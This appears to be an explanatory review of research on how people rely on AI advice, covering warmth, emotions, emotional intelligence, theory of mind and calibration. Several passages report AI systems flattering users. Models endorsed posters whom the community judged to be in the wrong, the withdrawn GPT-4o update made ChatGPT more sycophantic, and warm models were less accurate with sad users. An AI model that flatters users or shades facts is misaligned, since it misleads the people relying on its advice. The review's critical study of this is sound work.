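Warmth adds about three points to users' accuracy if the AI stays equally accurate. A seven-point fall in the AI's accuracy removes most of that gain. With a 12-point fall, like the one for sad users, users' final accuracy would be about 66%, lower than with the neutral AI.

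### Flattery

Users can correct a mistake with an AI's help only if the AI disagrees with them. If it adopts the mistake instead, judging its advice better won't help, because they have no conflicting advice to consider. They may also become surer of the wrong answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery in personal advice, where no answer key exists. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. Eleven language models still approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. Models of this generation did well on emotional intelligence tests, so being able to identify people's feelings evidently doesn't stop a model from taking the user's side.

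The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose actions the AI endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

People rated the flattering AI's responses as better, trusted its ability and integrity more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", although it had only endorsed their view. The flattery increased their trust even though it made the advice worse.

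Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them less so. Reddit verdicts are also a debatable standard, since the community may have been wrong about some conflicts. But most people would expect a good adviser to mention the other person's point of view, and the flattering replies did so less often.

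One of the experiments also tested flattery and warmth separately. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in a tone that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Approval changed how strongly people felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but tone had no significant effect on either.

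This finding suggests that in Mizrak and colleagues' experiment, where the message was both approving and warm, the approving words may have mattered more than the tone. But their task concerned population figures, while this study concerned guilt and apology, so tone could still affect how people use factual advice.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update and developers' guidelines

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Its training changes had included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the update had done well in tests and the users who tried it had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

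Cheng and colleagues' findings help explain how this could happen. If people prefer replies that approve of them, a developer who trains a model on their ratings will tend to get one that flatters users. Asking users whether they trust or like the model won't reveal the problem, because flattery raises those scores. Standard ability tests may also miss it, as they did with most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

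Developers ask for both warmth and honesty in their published guidelines. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI's aims include "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and Anthropic's include a "warm relationship" with users. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI also tells them to help users rather than flatter them, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for tact without dishonesty and warns against encouraging reliance that is not in the user's real interest.

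These documents describe how developers want a model to behave, but it may not behave that way. Their aims can also conflict in a single reply. If a grieving user asks whether an earlier visit to the doctor would have saved a parent, the kindest answer and the most accurate one may differ. A guideline against lying doesn't determine what the model should mention first or how much it should say.

### The case for warmth

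The strongest practical argument for warmth is that people often reject good advice, as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study did. If an AI is usually right when it disagrees with people, warmth that makes them more willing to accept its advice will improve their decisions, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

Based on Mizrak and colleagues' figures, the warmer manner would raise users' accuracy if the AI was right in more than about 38% of its disagreements with them. If warmth increased reliance on right and wrong advice equally, the AI would need to be right in more than half. Many current systems would meet either threshold on questions that their users find hard. But warmth increases reliance on a bad AI just as much as on a good one. Telling people how accurate the AI has been on similar questions could also make them more willing to follow a good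 system, and would give them a reason to ignore a poor one.

Warmth might also encourage people to say more. Members of the public often left out important details when they asked chatbots for medical advice, and a chatbot can't take account of a symptom that the user doesn't mention. People may be more open with an assistant that seems patient and doesn't judge them, which would improve the advice itself as well as their willingness to follow it. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between warm and ordinary models was widest when users expressed sadness. Developers who use warmth to encourage people to share their feelings therefore need to check how accurate the model is when they do.

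A third argument is that some advice helps only if people keep following it. Exercise or language practice does little good if the user gives up after a week. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which human-like features, such as a face, improved learning. They also cite evidence that people lose less trust in a human-like system after seeing it make mistakes. That could keep someone with a good tutor after one error, but it could equally keep them with a bad one. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that flattered them, so willingness to return is not a measure of benefit either.

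These arguments don't require an AI to agree with its users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, a warm manner did not noticeably weaken the effect of a critical reply, so an AI can apparently be friendly while telling people they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. It is still unclear whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

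## Whether emotionally intelligent users trust AI more wisely

People bring feelings to a conversation with an AI that are unrelated to how the AI behaves. They may dismiss a good suggestion because they have just argued with a colleague, or accept a bad one because they are in a grateful mood. Emotional intelligence could help, because a person who knows where a feeling came from can leave it out of the decision.

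### How unrelated feelings affect advice-taking

Psychologists call a feeling incidental if something unrelated to the decision caused it, and integral if the decision itself did. When someone asks an AI a question about tax, irritation about a traffic jam is incidental, while unease at an answer that looks wrong is integral.

*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) tested whether anger and gratitude caused by an unrelated event change how people use advice. In the first experiment, 109 students estimated the weights of three people from photographs. Each student then watched a film clip of a man being treated unfairly, a man receiving an unexpected favour from his co-workers, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. After a short writing task, the students saw estimates that supposedly came from another participant and could revise their own. A second experiment, with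 107 people, also measured how much they trusted the other participant.

| Feeling | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Trust in the adviser (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 2.39 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.67 |

Trust accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in advice-taking between grateful and angry people. Grateful people also became more accurate. In the first experiment, their final estimates were off by about 14 pounds on average, compared with 17 for the neutral group and 19 for the angry group. But the advice was always within ten pounds of the true weight, so following it more closely was likely to improve anyone's estimate. Gino and Schweitzer point out that gratitude could make people less accurate if the advice were bad. Their results show that people's readiness to follow advice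 changed, but not whether they became better or worse at judging it.

Readers have reason to be cautious about the size of these effects. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers, Schweitzer states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. This makes independent replication more important, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the paper.

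One similar experiment found almost no effect of emotion on advice taking. In a master's thesis, *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, Kalker (2020) analysed data from 151 online workers who wrote about something that had made them angry or grateful, or about a normal day. The average weight of advice was 0.28 for the angry group, 0.29 for the neutral group and 0.31 for the grateful group. The gap between the angry and grateful groups was about 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.66 in Gino and Schweitzer's first experiment. With about 50 people in each group, Kalker would almost certainly have detected an effect half as large as the original.

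Kalker's neutral group felt about as grateful as neutral, so comparisons with that group are hard to interpret. That problem doesn't explain why the angry and grateful groups took advice so similarly, because the writing task clearly made their feelings differ. On a scale from 0 to 8, average anger was 5.0 in the angry group and 1.0 in the grateful group. Kalker also asked both groups to imagine that the advice came from the person who had angered or helped them, which should have strengthened the effect. This one thesis makes a large effect of unrelated feelings on advice-taking less certain, but it doesn't overturn the original finding.

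Anxiety may do more harm than anger or gratitude. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012) reports that anxiety lowers people's confidence in themselves, which makes them seek more advice and rely on it more. It also reports that anxious people failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. Gino and Schweitzer co-wrote this paper, so it isn't independent support for their earlier work.

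### Knowing where a feeling comes from

The best evidence that emotional skill keeps irrelevant feelings from influencing decisions comes from *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, a 2013 paper by Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté. They studied emotion-understanding ability, the part of emotional intelligence that includes working out what caused a feeling. They expected people with more of this ability to recognise that anxiety about one thing was irrelevant to a decision about another.

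In the first of two experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, 108 students took the MSCEIT, an ability test of emotional intelligence. Some then had one minute to prepare a speech they believed the researchers would film, while others prepared a grocery list. All of them chose between $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10. Among those preparing a speech, lower scorers took the gamble 16.7% of the time and higher scorers 48.3%. Among those preparing a grocery list, scores made little difference.

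In the second experiment, 132 people took the same test and prepared either a speech or a list. They could then leave an email address to get information about a flu vaccination clinic. The researchers told them that going without the vaccine was the riskier choice. This time, they also told some participants that preparing a speech naturally makes people anxious.

| People preparing a speech | Lower scorers choosing the risk | Higher scorers choosing the risk |
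|---|---|---|
| Not told why they might feel anxious | 7.3% | 65.9% |
| Told why they might feel anxious | 46% | 49.8% |

The explanation almost removed the difference between the two groups, which supports Yip and Côté's account. It also suggests that people may not need much emotional skill if somebody reminds them where their anxiety comes from. The figures are rough because each of the four groups had only about 33 of the 132 people.

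These experiments measured risk-taking, and no one received advice. People with higher scores also didn't necessarily make better decisions. A one-in-ten chance of $10 is worth $1 on average, so neither choice in the first experiment was better financially, and Yip stresses that declining information about the vaccine wasn't necessarily wise. The experiments found that anxiety affected some people's choices less, and extending this finding to advice is an inference.

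Kalker tested whether emotional intelligence weakened the effect of anger and gratitude on advice-taking, and found no sign that it did. But anger and gratitude barely affected advice-taking in that experiment, so there was little effect to weaken. Kalker also measured emotional intelligence with a self-report questionnaire, so the result provides little evidence about people who can actually identify the causes of their feelings.

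### How much discounting a feeling could help

People who discount an irrelevant feeling go back to using advice as they normally would, which may be poorly. Gino and Schweitzer note that people who are as well informed as their adviser should give the advice a weight of about 0.5. Emotionally neutral participants gave it about half that. Grateful participants came close to 0.5, although they had no good reason to trust the adviser more. An emotionally intelligent participant who recognised that the gratitude came from a film clip and ignored it would probably have been less accurate as a result.

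Being steady could still help someone who makes many decisions in different moods. In an invented example, a user spends half the time feeling grateful and half feeling angry. The user is equally good at judging advice in both moods (a sensitivity of 0.59), but much readier to accept it when grateful:

| Mood | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Grateful | 80% | 60% |
| Angry | 40% | 20% |
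| Average of the two | 60% | 40% |
| Steady and unbiased, with the same sensitivity | 62% | 38% |

Removing the effect of mood raises the share of right advice that users follow by less than two percentage points and lowers the share of wrong advice they follow by the same amount. The gain is small even though the mood swings are large, because steadying users' readiness to follow advice doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong. Emotional skill would have to do more than that to improve their reliance much. For example, it might keep anxiety from interfering with their judgement of the advice.

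### Whether feelings affect trust in AI in the same way

The adviser in Gino and Schweitzer's experiments was supposedly another person. Earlier work by Dunn and Schweitzer gives a reason to expect different results with a machine. They found that anger and gratitude, which other people usually cause, affected how far participants trusted others, while guilt and pride, which usually come from one's own actions, did not. Anger at a colleague might therefore affect trust in an AI only if the user thinks of the AI as something like another person. If so, the effect should be stronger with a chatty assistant than with a spreadsheet formula, though this is only a prediction.

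Feelings about the AI itself are clearly related to trust. In *Do emotions matter in AI?* (2026), Babiker, Almourad and colleagues surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in Arab Gulf countries. Participants read four scenarios that combined high or low automation with high or low stakes, then rated the risk, their emotional response and their trust. In both samples, people who saw more risk in an AI trusted it less, and their emotional response accounted for at least part of that link.

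For UK participants in the scenario with low automation and low stakes, perceived risk no longer predicted trust once the researchers accounted for emotional response. In the other UK scenarios and all four Gulf scenarios, emotional response accounted for only part of the link between perceived risk and trust. The links between risk, emotional response and trust were generally stronger when the stakes were higher.

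This pattern fits the idea that perceived danger makes people uneasy and that unease lowers their trust. But participants gave all three ratings in the same survey, so distrust could also have made them feel uneasy and see more risk. Their feelings were integral, meaning that they were responses to the AI in the scenario, and may have reflected something real about it. A user who feels uneasy because an AI's answer contradicts itself should take that feeling seriously. Emotional intelligence would help users distinguish that feeling from unease about an exam or an argument at home.

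Users would also have to recognise feelings that come from the AI's manner, such as comfort from a sympathetic reply. A user who realises they like an answer because it took their side can reconsider the advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many of the people who called a flattering AI "objective" had apparently not made this connection.

Babiker and colleagues conclude that people need both awareness of their emotions and rational judgement to calibrate their trust. That is plausible, but their survey didn't measure emotional intelligence or compare participants' trust with how well any real AI performed. They also suggest that promoting positive feelings can increase trust, which would help users only if they had trusted the AI too little.

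### Less trust among people with higher scores

Questionnaires give more direct evidence on emotional intelligence and trust in AI, though all of it concerns how emotionally capable people believe they are. Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy. Higher trait emotional intelligence went with slightly less use of AI and less trust in it:

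| Answer about AI | Correlation with trait emotional intelligence | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| It does some tasks better than humans | −0.18 | 3.2% |
| I ask it how to behave in certain situations | −0.17 | 2.9% |
| It gives better advice than my friends | −0.15 | 2.3% |
| It gives better advice than my family | −0.14 | 2.0% |
| I use it for school or work | −0.11 | 1.2% |
| Its information is accurate | −0.08 | 0.6% |

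The last correlation was not statistically significant, and neither were those for looking up general information, sharing personal data or believing that the data were safe. Piombo and colleagues write that emotional intelligence was negatively associated with all aspects of AI use and trust, but their figures show a clear link for only five of the nine questions. The question about accuracy, which is the closest to calibrated trust, had almost no link with emotional intelligence.

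The correlations also seem to combine adolescents and parents, although the paper doesn't say so. With only the 170 adolescents, the 95% confidence interval around −0.17 would run from about −0.31 to −0.02. The published interval runs from −0.27 to −0.07, which fits a sample of about 345 people. Because adolescents asked AI for advice more often than parents did, combining the groups could produce a correlation that reflects differences between generations.

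The difference between adolescents and parents was too small to explain much of the result. On the five-point scale for asking how to behave, adolescents averaged about 1.8 and parents about 1.5, based on the published answers. Even if parents scored half a standard deviation higher on emotional intelligence, this gap would produce a correlation of only about −0.03.

More seriously, the paper's wording suggests that the parents filled in a version of the emotional intelligence questionnaire about their child, while the adolescents rated themselves. If so, about half the data pairs a child's emotional intelligence with a parent's use of AI, and the combined correlation doesn't describe any one group of users.

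Parenting may also explain part of the link. Authoritarian parenting, which is strict and allows little discussion, was correlated with lower emotional intelligence (−0.31) and with asking AI for advice more often (0.34). Controlling for this parenting style would reduce the correlation between emotional intelligence and asking for advice from −0.17 to about −0.07. This is a rough estimate, because the published correlations seem to come from different sets of participants. But some adolescents may well ask an AI how to behave because they can't easily ask their parents.

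Piombo and colleagues also divided 47 matched pairs of parents and adolescents into two clusters. They called 62% of the adolescents "balanced users" and the rest "at-risk users". The at-risk group had lower emotional intelligence (4.30 against 4.87 on a seven-point scale), less family support and more trust in AI. The researchers had used these same characteristics to form the clusters, so these differences were to be expected. They didn't measure whether the "at-risk" adolescents received bad advice or were harmed.

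### More trust among people with higher scores

Other studies have found the opposite relationship. For the master's thesis *Trusting the Machine*, Sprenger (2025) asked 324 people to consider a recommendation from a robo-adviser, a program that gives automated investment advice. Participants first read a text that emphasised either the advantages or the disadvantages of robo-advisers, then answered questions about their investment goals and received a recommendation to buy a fictional portfolio.

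People who rated themselves as more emotionally intelligent trusted the advice more (a correlation of 0.33, or 11% of the variation) and were more willing to follow it (0.24, or 6%). After Sprenger accounted for agreeableness, financial literacy, education and other differences, the link with trust remained, but the link with willingness to follow the advice weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

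Sprenger also cites several earlier studies with similar findings. In one, by Rokaya and colleagues, emotional intelligence predicted students' willingness to use chatbots for educational tasks. In another, by Kambur, people with higher emotional intelligence had a better opinion of AI's accuracy and reliability.

Some of these correlations may come from the way people answer questionnaires. Someone who tends to agree with statements will agree both that they understand their own emotions and that an AI adviser is reliable. The two scores would then rise together even if emotional skill had no effect on trust. An ability test would avoid the problem, because agreeing with everything doesn't earn a high score.

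The text participants read about robo-advisers influenced their willingness to follow the recommendation far more than their emotional intelligence did. After reading a positive text, 73.8% said they would follow it, compared with 32.1% after a negative one. If emotionally intelligent people are better at resisting persuasion, the text should have affected them less. Sprenger didn't test this, but suggests it for later research.

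The Italian and robo-adviser findings may both be correct for the people surveyed. Piombo and colleagues asked adolescents and parents whether an AI gives better advice than friends or family. Someone who gets on well with other people may have good reason to say no. Sprenger asked mostly well-educated adults about a financial service, for which close friends are a less useful alternative. The two studies also used different questionnaires, so "emotional intelligence" didn't mean exactly the same thing in both.

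### Why neither result shows better judgement

Lower trust in AI is wiser only if the AI is less accurate than more trusting users assume. Piombo and colleagues interpret lower trust as critical thinking, and higher trust could be interpreted as openness to useful technology, but both interpretations depend on how good the AI's advice is.

The same applies to comparisons with other people. A teenager who believes an AI gives better advice than their friends may be overestimating the AI or have friends who give bad advice. In the Italian survey, people who reported less family support were more likely to say AI advises better than their family (a correlation of −0.31), which may be true for some of them.

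Sprenger's experiment can't settle the matter either, because everyone received the same recommendation and there was no right answer about whether to accept it. The portfolio was fictional, and the recommendation didn't depend on participants' goals, although the text presented it as tailored advice. Readily accepting it could therefore reflect too little care as easily as good judgement.

Yip and Côté's study is the only one described here that measured emotional intelligence with an ability test, and its participants received no advice. Kalker, Piombo and colleagues, and Sprenger used questionnaires about people's emotional skill, and none of them varied how accurate the advice was. These studies therefore don't show whether people with more emotional ability are better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

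A suitable experiment would give people an ability test of emotional intelligence, make some of them anxious or angry for an unrelated reason, and then offer them AI advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It would set the advice's accuracy independently of participants' first answers and measure each person's sensitivity and bias separately. If emotional skill only protects people from irrelevant moods, it should matter mainly in the anxious and angry groups. If it also helps people judge advice, emotionally skilled people should show higher sensitivity in a neutral mood too.

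Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If emotional ability and sensitivity were both measured perfectly, researchers would need about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 between them. But estimates of individual sensitivity are rough. If half the variation in them were random error, the correlation would appear as only 0.14, and the researchers would need about 390 people. They would also have to test participants' reasoning, which overlaps with emotional ability and could help people spot an AI's mistakes.

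## Which other abilities predict good use of AI

Understanding others includes recognising their feelings and inferring what they know, believe or want, an ability called theory of mind. Theory of mind may be more useful with an AI, because chatbots often give poor answers when they lack information that the user has. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to shorten "the second paragraph" without pasting in the text has wrongly assumed that the chatbot has access to it.

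### Working out what the AI knows

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tested whether theory of mind predicts how well people work with AI. They reanalysed *ChatBench*, a public dataset of multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they used, 667 people each answered at least three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got 55.5% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone.

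Raw scores are hard to compare because different people answered different questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used an item response model, which places people and questions on a single scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and to 88% if it is two units higher.

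In the model, each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and each question has a separate difficulty for each situation. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1 for people alone and 0 for people with AI. Ana has an ability of 1 in both situations, while Ben has 0 alone and 2 with AI. Ana is more likely to answer correctly alone (50% against 27%), but Ben is more likely to do so with AI (88% against 73%).

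A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted people's answers clearly better than a model with one ability per person. This is evidence that working with AI takes a separate ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, so solo ability accounted for only about 12% of the variation in ability with AI.

That figure probably exaggerates how separate the abilities are, because three questions measure solo ability only roughly. Among participants who answered six questions alone, in two sets of three, the correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.64. Solo ability on the first set correlated with solo ability on the second at only 0.82, even though both sets tested the same thing, so the 0.64 should be compared with 0.82 rather than 1. It is still lower, so the abilities do seem to differ.

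Riedl and Weidmann measured theory of mind by having the language model GPT-4.1 score each user's messages from 0 to 5. Users gained credit for noticing what the AI didn't know, stating their goals, asking for reasons or challenging a mistake. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* gives the example of a user who admitted to being bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old. Other users wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question.

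People who scored higher on theory of mind did better with AI. Their scores correlated at 0.22 with the part of their ability with AI that solo ability didn't explain, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that part. Riedl and Weidmann found no clear link between theory of mind and performance alone, but they couldn't rule one out. On the model's scale, the estimated link was 0.40 for people working alone, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99. The link was an estimated 0.65 higher when people worked with AI, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26. So there is evidence that theory of mind matters more with AI than without it, but it is weak.

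A more serious problem is that the scores came from the same messages that produced the outcome. A clear message gets a better response from the AI, which makes a correct final answer more likely, whether or not the user thought about what the AI knew. The scoring instructions add to the problem by treating a missing question as a sign of poor theory of mind, since anyone who leaves out the question will get a useless reply.

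A further analysis partly avoids this. Riedl and Weidmann predicted the quality of the AI's response to each question from the user's average score on all the other questions. This average still predicted response quality, while solo ability did not. The link also held after they accounted for the length, readability and spelling of the messages. The scores therefore seem to capture a lasting habit, but that habit could simply be writing clear instructions. GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of the responses, so its preferences could have influenced both measures. People got better responses when they kept closer to the question's original wording, which suggests that pasting it in unchanged often worked well.

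People often disagree about what theory of mind looks like in a chat message. Riedl and Weidmann asked 32 people to score a sample of 120 conversations, and the reliability of a single person's score was only 0.13, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They report a reliability of 0.83 for the averaged human scores, but that would require about 32 ratings of every conversation. Each conversation received about five, which should give a reliability of about 0.43. Different language models agreed much more closely, though they may all be scoring the same wrong features.

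The Northeastern article presents the finding as a reason to "try empathy", which goes beyond the evidence. Most of the scoring concerned knowledge and goals rather than feelings. Riedl and Weidmann also tried a narrower score that left out friendly touches such as greetings and thanks. A typical difference between users on this score had about the same effect as one on the broader score, so friendliness probably does not explain the benefit.

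### Leading a team of AI agents

Testing people's emotional skill before they work with the AI avoids the problem of scoring their messages. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gave 249 people such a test and then had them lead six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and everyone communicated by text.

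The teams solved "hidden profile" puzzles, in which no member has enough information to find the answer alone. In one puzzle, a team had to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it. Some clues were known to everyone, while others were private. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were irrelevant. The followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, combine what they knew and divide 100 points among five possible answers. A good leader, one standard deviation above average, found the best possible answer 53% of the time, compared with 10% for a bad leader, one standard deviation below average.

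People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. Their scores with humans and with AI correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. The corrected correlation was still 0.69 after they removed the contribution of skills such as typing and solving the puzzles alone, so those skills explain only part of the link.

In the emotion test, participants had to identify the emotion on each of 35 AI-generated faces from six options. The test measures ability, whereas the studies linking trait emotional intelligence with trust in AI used questionnaires, but it covers only one branch of emotional intelligence, perceiving emotions. Scores correlated at 0.45 with success in leading humans and 0.37 with success in leading AI agents, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation with leading AI agents fell to 0.24 when the researchers controlled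 for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and to 0.16 when they controlled instead for how well participants solved the puzzles on their own.

Recognising faces predicted success with agents that have no faces, which is odd. People who read emotions well may also be attentive in conversation, or participants who concentrated harder may have done better on every test. A weak link remained after controlling for skill at the solo puzzles, which should remove some of the effect of concentration. Reasoning tests are imperfect, though, so part of the 0.24 may still reflect reasoning.

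A positive tone mattered less with AI teams. Leaders whose messages were one standard deviation more positive scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher with human teams and about 0.12 higher with AI teams, though the AI result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Leaders who asked more questions and exchanged more turns did better with both kinds of team, but those who wrote more words did not. Tone may matter less with AI because an AI agent will normally share its clues when asked, without the encouragement that might motivate a tired person.

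### Why these results don't show better judgement of advice

Both studies measured performance, which can improve without users getting any better at telling good advice from bad. For example, if two users accept everything an AI tells them, the one who writes clear messages might get right answers 80% of the time, and the one who writes vague messages 65% of the time.

Riedl and Weidmann have some indirect evidence that good users do more than accept the AI's answers. They divided the questions into those the AI could solve alone and those it couldn't, and estimated people's ability with AI separately for each set. The two estimates correlated at 0.80. Somebody who simply accepted the AI's answers should have done well on the first set and badly on the second. But knowing the subject helps with both sets, and an AI that fails a question alone may solve it after a user's follow-up. The result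 is therefore consistent with good users being able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but it doesn't measure that ability.

Readiness to follow advice can also make someone look skilled. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed data from 1,621 people in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where participants could not converse with the AI. Participants differed in how much they deferred to the AI, in some tasks nearly as much as they differed in judgement. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't. Their ranking by accuracy would therefore depend on how reliable the AI was, as with users A and B in the earlier example.

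Weidmann and colleagues' puzzles tested a skill less closely related to judging advice. Leaders had to gather all the clues from their AI followers and ignore the irrelevant ones. A leader could do this very well and still accept a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot.

### Knowing how often one is right

People need some idea of their own accuracy to tell when an AI is likely to be more accurate. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. They randomly assigned some participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. These participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

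The researchers measured how well calibrated people were about themselves on photographs without AI:

calibration = −|average confidence − share of right answers|

The best possible score is 0. Someone who is right 65% of the time and 67% confident on average scores −0.02, while someone equally accurate but 85% confident scores −0.20. The second person will be tempted to overrule an AI that is right 75% of the time.

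Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 20% more from the AI. If the average gain were five percentage points, they would gain six. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. But people with low ability tended to be worse calibrated, so many of those who most needed the AI's help made poor use of it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were well calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did.

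In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin, who co-wrote the earlier paper, looked for the same pattern in data from 227 radiologists who had assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. Average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 0.49 percentage points, about as much as the average gain. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less, partly because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

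Martin's result is less robust than the original. It lost statistical significance when he compared confidence with accuracy separately at each confidence level, and narrowly missed significance when he weighted every radiologist equally. The direction was the same in both analyses, so the result modestly supports the original finding but doesn't firmly replicate it.

Neither result shows that well-calibrated people are better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Most people are overconfident, so among equally accurate people, the better calibrated are usually less sure of themselves. They may benefit simply because they accept more advice from an AI that performs better than they do. Good average calibration, whether a person's or an AI's, also doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

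*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) comes closer to showing a benefit in individual cases. When participants disagreed with an AI, those who had done an exercise to calibrate their confidence were more likely to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, unlike that of participants who had not done the exercise. But they were already 78% accurate before they saw the AI's advice, so better use of the AI explains only part of their success.

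Overconfidence may also affect who chooses to work with AI. In Weidmann and colleagues' study, people who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead AI agents again (a correlation of 0.29). Leaders who judged their own performance more accurately did slightly better with AI teams, but the correlation was only 0.16 and could be due to chance.

### AI literacy and the confidence it brings

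The evidence so far links AI literacy more clearly with confidence than with good judgment of AI's answers, though knowing how AI works ought to help people judge them. Among the people who used AI to solve law school logic problems in Fernandes and colleagues' study, those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less precisely.

Similarly, Cau and Spano (2025) found in *Beyond Awareness* that people with higher AI literacy rated their own abilities more highly, both before and after the AI was introduced. They report no matching advantage in accuracy. In their main experiment, 159 participants predicted others' incomes, first alone and with feedback on their confidence, and then with one of two kinds of AI help or none.

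Literacy may fail to help because, like a general warning about an AI's weaknesses, it doesn't identify particular errors. Questionnaires on how well people think they understand AI may not measure whether they know where a system tends to fail. Like trait emotional intelligence, self-rated literacy partly reflects how highly people think of themselves.

Enthusiasm for technology doesn't seem to help either. Küper and colleagues asked the dermatologists in their experiment how much they liked exploring technical systems and how much they felt in control when using them. Neither answer predicted their trust in the AI or how strongly they relied on it.

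### Experience and expertise

The same dermatologists had 0 to 50 years of experience, averaging about 15. Those with more experience trusted the AI less, so they corrected fewer of their own mistakes after right advice and kept more of their right answers after wrong advice. Each additional ten years of experience changed both rates by roughly one percentage point through its effect on trust.

Dermatologists who generally trusted technology showed the opposite pattern. Each additional point on the five-point scale of general trust in technology raised the share of mistakes they corrected by about 2.5 percentage points through its effect on trust, and lowered the share of right answers they kept by about 3 percentage points. Experience and general trust in technology therefore both changed how readily the dermatologists followed advice, but neither clearly improved their ability to judge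 it.

Experience didn't help them benefit from the AI either. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years of experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among the rest, a difference in gains that could easily be due to chance. But the more experienced group was hardly better to begin with, so years of practice were a poor measure of expertise on this task, perhaps because the dermatologists had to judge each lesion from a photograph, without touching it or asking the patient anything.

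Skill did help people catch errors in studies that measured it more directly, such as Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers. Someone who knows the right answer can recognise a wrong one without knowing anything about AI. But people often consult an AI on subjects they know little about, where they lack this advantage.

### Reasoning and styles of thinking

When the information needed to check an AI's advice is available, reasoning can partly substitute for expertise. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) built a test around this idea and gave it to 780 employed adults in Türkiye. Its 24 workplace scenarios, in areas such as logistics and finance, each included advice from an AI and the evidence needed to assess it. To score well, participants had to accept sound recommendations and notice when others contained errors or conflicted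 with the evidence.

People who did well on this test also tended to do well on tests of reasoning, working memory, processing speed and attention. What they said about themselves and AI generally predicted their scores less well. Reasoning was associated with detecting the AI's errors, and working memory with combining its advice with other evidence. The link with working memory makes sense because people have to keep several facts in mind to compare them.

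Scores on the test correlated at 0.41 with a separate measure of how well people make decisions at work. The scores explained about an additional 10% of the variation in that measure after accounting for background, experience with AI, other cognitive tests and self-reports. An employer choosing someone to check an AI's work might therefore learn more by testing candidates on samples of good and bad AI advice than by giving them a questionnaire about AI skills.

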